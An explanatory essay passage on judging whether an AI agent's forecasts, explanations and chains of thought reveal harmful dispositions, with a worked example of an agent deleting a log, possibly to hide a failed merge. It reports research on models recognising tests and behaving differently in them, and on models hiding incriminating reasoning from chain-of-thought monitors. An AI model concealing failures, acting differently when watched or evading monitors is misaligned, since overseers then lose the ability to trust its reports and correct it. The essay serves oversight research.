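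A stated reason may also suggest a strong test even if it is weak evidence itself. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent deleted a log to hide a failure, and an 80% chance that it was following the instruction to leave the workspace clean. The agent says it was tidying. If 70% of concealing agents and 80% of tidying agents would say this, the estimate of concealment falls only to 18%. The developer then replays the merge without the instruction, and the deletions continue. If that result is nine times as likely when the agent is concealing a failure as when it is tidying, the estimate rises to about 66%. Nearly all of the change comes from the replay, but the explanation suggested which instruction to remove.

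### Three statements from one model

A forecast, an explanation and a chain of thought that all indicate a harmful disposition should count as three separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If they are, and each has a likelihood ratio of 5, the combined ratio is 125, which raises a 10% estimate to 93%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the ratio remains 5 and the estimate should rise only to 36%.

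Multiplying is valid only if, once the developer knows whether the agent has the disposition, one statement gives no further information about the next. That is very unlikely here. The same training shaped all three statements, so a model that learned to describe itself as a careful assistant may do so before the merge, during it and afterwards. An explanation given the next morning is usually written with the chain of thought in context and can paraphrase it. An agent with a reason to hide the deletion also has that reason on all three occasions.

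Asking a model for the same forecast again doesn't help much, because it can repeat a poor forecast consistently. Blandfort and Pawar trained a program to combine models' forecasts based on the exact test items with the measured behaviour of other models. On each test, the combination predicted about as well as the better of the two sources alone, so the forecasts added little where other models' behaviour was the better guide.

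The developer can reduce the agent's copying from its chain of thought by removing that reasoning from the transcript before asking for an explanation. Agreement between the two would then be somewhat stronger evidence, although both would still come from the same network. Disagreement is more useful because it can give the developer a second possible cause to test, as when the agent's reasoning that night mentions that the manager will read the log but its explanation mentions only tidiness.

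A chain of thought that mentions nothing suspicious is becoming weaker evidence that a model has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do when instructed than of what it does unprompted.

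### Checking a forecast

1. **Forecast.** The developer describes particular failed merges, one per fresh conversation, and asks on how many of 100 such nights the agent would delete the log. The developer records the answers before running anything.
2. **Control question.** The developer asks the same questions about capable AI agents in general, the generic-agent control that did at least as well in Blandfort and Pawar's study.
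3. **Run.** The agent works through each merge many times, and the developer counts the deletions.
4. **Score.** The developer compares both sets of predictions with the counts and looks for an advantage over the control.

Here is an invented result for three kinds of night.

| Night | Agent's forecast | Control | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Deadline | 0% | 10% | 8% |
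| Deadline, and the manager is angry | 1% | 20% | 25% |

The agent's forecasts missed by 11 percentage points on average, and the control's by 3. The agent ranked the worst night highest, but so did the control. A developer with these results should use the control's forecasts for the next situation that hasn't been staged.

The run has to recreate the situations that the forecast described. Blandfort and Pawar measured models' behaviour in new scenarios written from the same descriptions as the original tests. Across all nine tests, the correlation between behaviour in the new scenarios and in the original tests was only +0.14, though it was +0.56 for agentic misalignment. Showing the scenario writer the exact original items didn't help. A developer who only loosely imitates the failed merge could therefore score the forecast against the wrong rate.

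The model's settings also have to be the same when it is asked for a forecast and when it is tested. Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its PropensityBench record with reasoning on but refused to answer it with reasoning off. The developer should count such refusals separately, because a refusal is neither a forecast of zero harmful behavior nor an admission of it.

### Checking an explanation

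1. **Explanation.** The developer asks an open question, such as "Why did you delete this file?", and doesn't suggest a reason.
2. **Implied prediction.** The developer writes down what the explanation implies for a changed situation. If the cleaning instruction caused the deletion, for example, removing it should cut deletions from 80% of replays to below 20%.
3. **Altered run.** The developer runs this counterfactual test, including the comparison with an unrelated line removed.
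4. **Score.** The developer checks whether the predicted drop occurred, and only in the version that should produce it.

Writing the prediction down first matters because an explanation can be reinterpreted to fit the result. After seeing that the deletions continued, an agent could say that it has a general habit of tidiness, and a sympathetic reader might accept that it had meant this all along. If an explanation implies no prediction that could fail, the developer should record it as untested.

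The developer can add a control here too, by giving a different model the same transcript and asking it to explain the deletion. If that model's explanation predicts the altered runs equally well, the agent's account may still be right, but the developer didn't need to ask the agent for it. The simulatability experiments suggest that the agent's advantage over the other model will often be small.

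### When the agent recognises the test

Both procedures compare a model's answer with its behaviour in a test, which the model may recognise as a test. To measure how much this matters, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compares how six OpenAI models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports results from a test of whether agents respect warnings. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, the models said in their reasoning that they were in a test.

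All six models did worse when they thought they were being tested, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this drop. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models are a small sample.

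A correct forecast could fail the check if the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose an agent forecasts that it will respect 80% of warnings, and in real use it does. If it respects only 55% in the test because it misreads the test's purpose, the developer will conclude that the forecast was too favorable. The opposite error occurs when an agent behaves well only in tests, because its false forecast of perfect conduct will match the test results.

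The developer also names the issue in the forecast question, whereas in a staged merge the agent has to guess what is being measured. The developer can partly allow for this by grouping runs according to what the agent writes in its reasoning about their purpose, then scoring each group separately. But the agent may still suspect a test in runs where it doesn't mention one. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was significant and not always verbalised.

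Anthropic has tried to measure this unspoken awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) discusses the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection because a developer can't correct a measured rate without knowing the direction of the error.

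The developer could instead look at behaviour in real use, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test. But this means letting the agent work on real ledgers, and the developer sees only the misconduct that monitoring catches. Replaying real conversations in a simulation is safer, but according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that the conversation is simulated. OpenAI also says that a setting one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. If so, a good record of checked forecasts from last year's model would be a poor reason to trust forecasts from this year's model.

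### What developers' safety reports use

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed evidence about their models' harmful tendencies, drawn mainly from what the models did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which an investigator searches for failures. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic draws on training monitoring, internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

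OpenAI does use one kind of statement by the model. Its monitors read chains of thought, which are records of work in progress rather than answers to questions about the model's character. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise reports that the model's written reasoning reflects its later behaviour well. It also cites as an improvement that Opus 4.8 leaves flawed code unreported less often than earlier models did. In that comparison, Anthropic treats the model's account of its own work as conduct to check.

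Anthropic gives direct self-reports a larger role in a different area, the assessment of model welfare. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes asking the model about its attitudes towards its own circumstances, and considers the answers alongside the model's behaviour and internal representations of emotion. The *System Card* also says that Anthropic remains deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences that matter morally.

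Anthropic also asks Claude for its opinion of the safety evidence. The Opus 4.8 card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the assessment of misalignment risk. That second review follows the overall assessment, which suggests that it is a comment on the conclusion rather than evidence for it. A misaligned model would have much the same reason as an honest one to approve a reassuring report, so Claude's approval should change a reader's estimate of risk very little. A specific objection would be more useful because a reader could check it.
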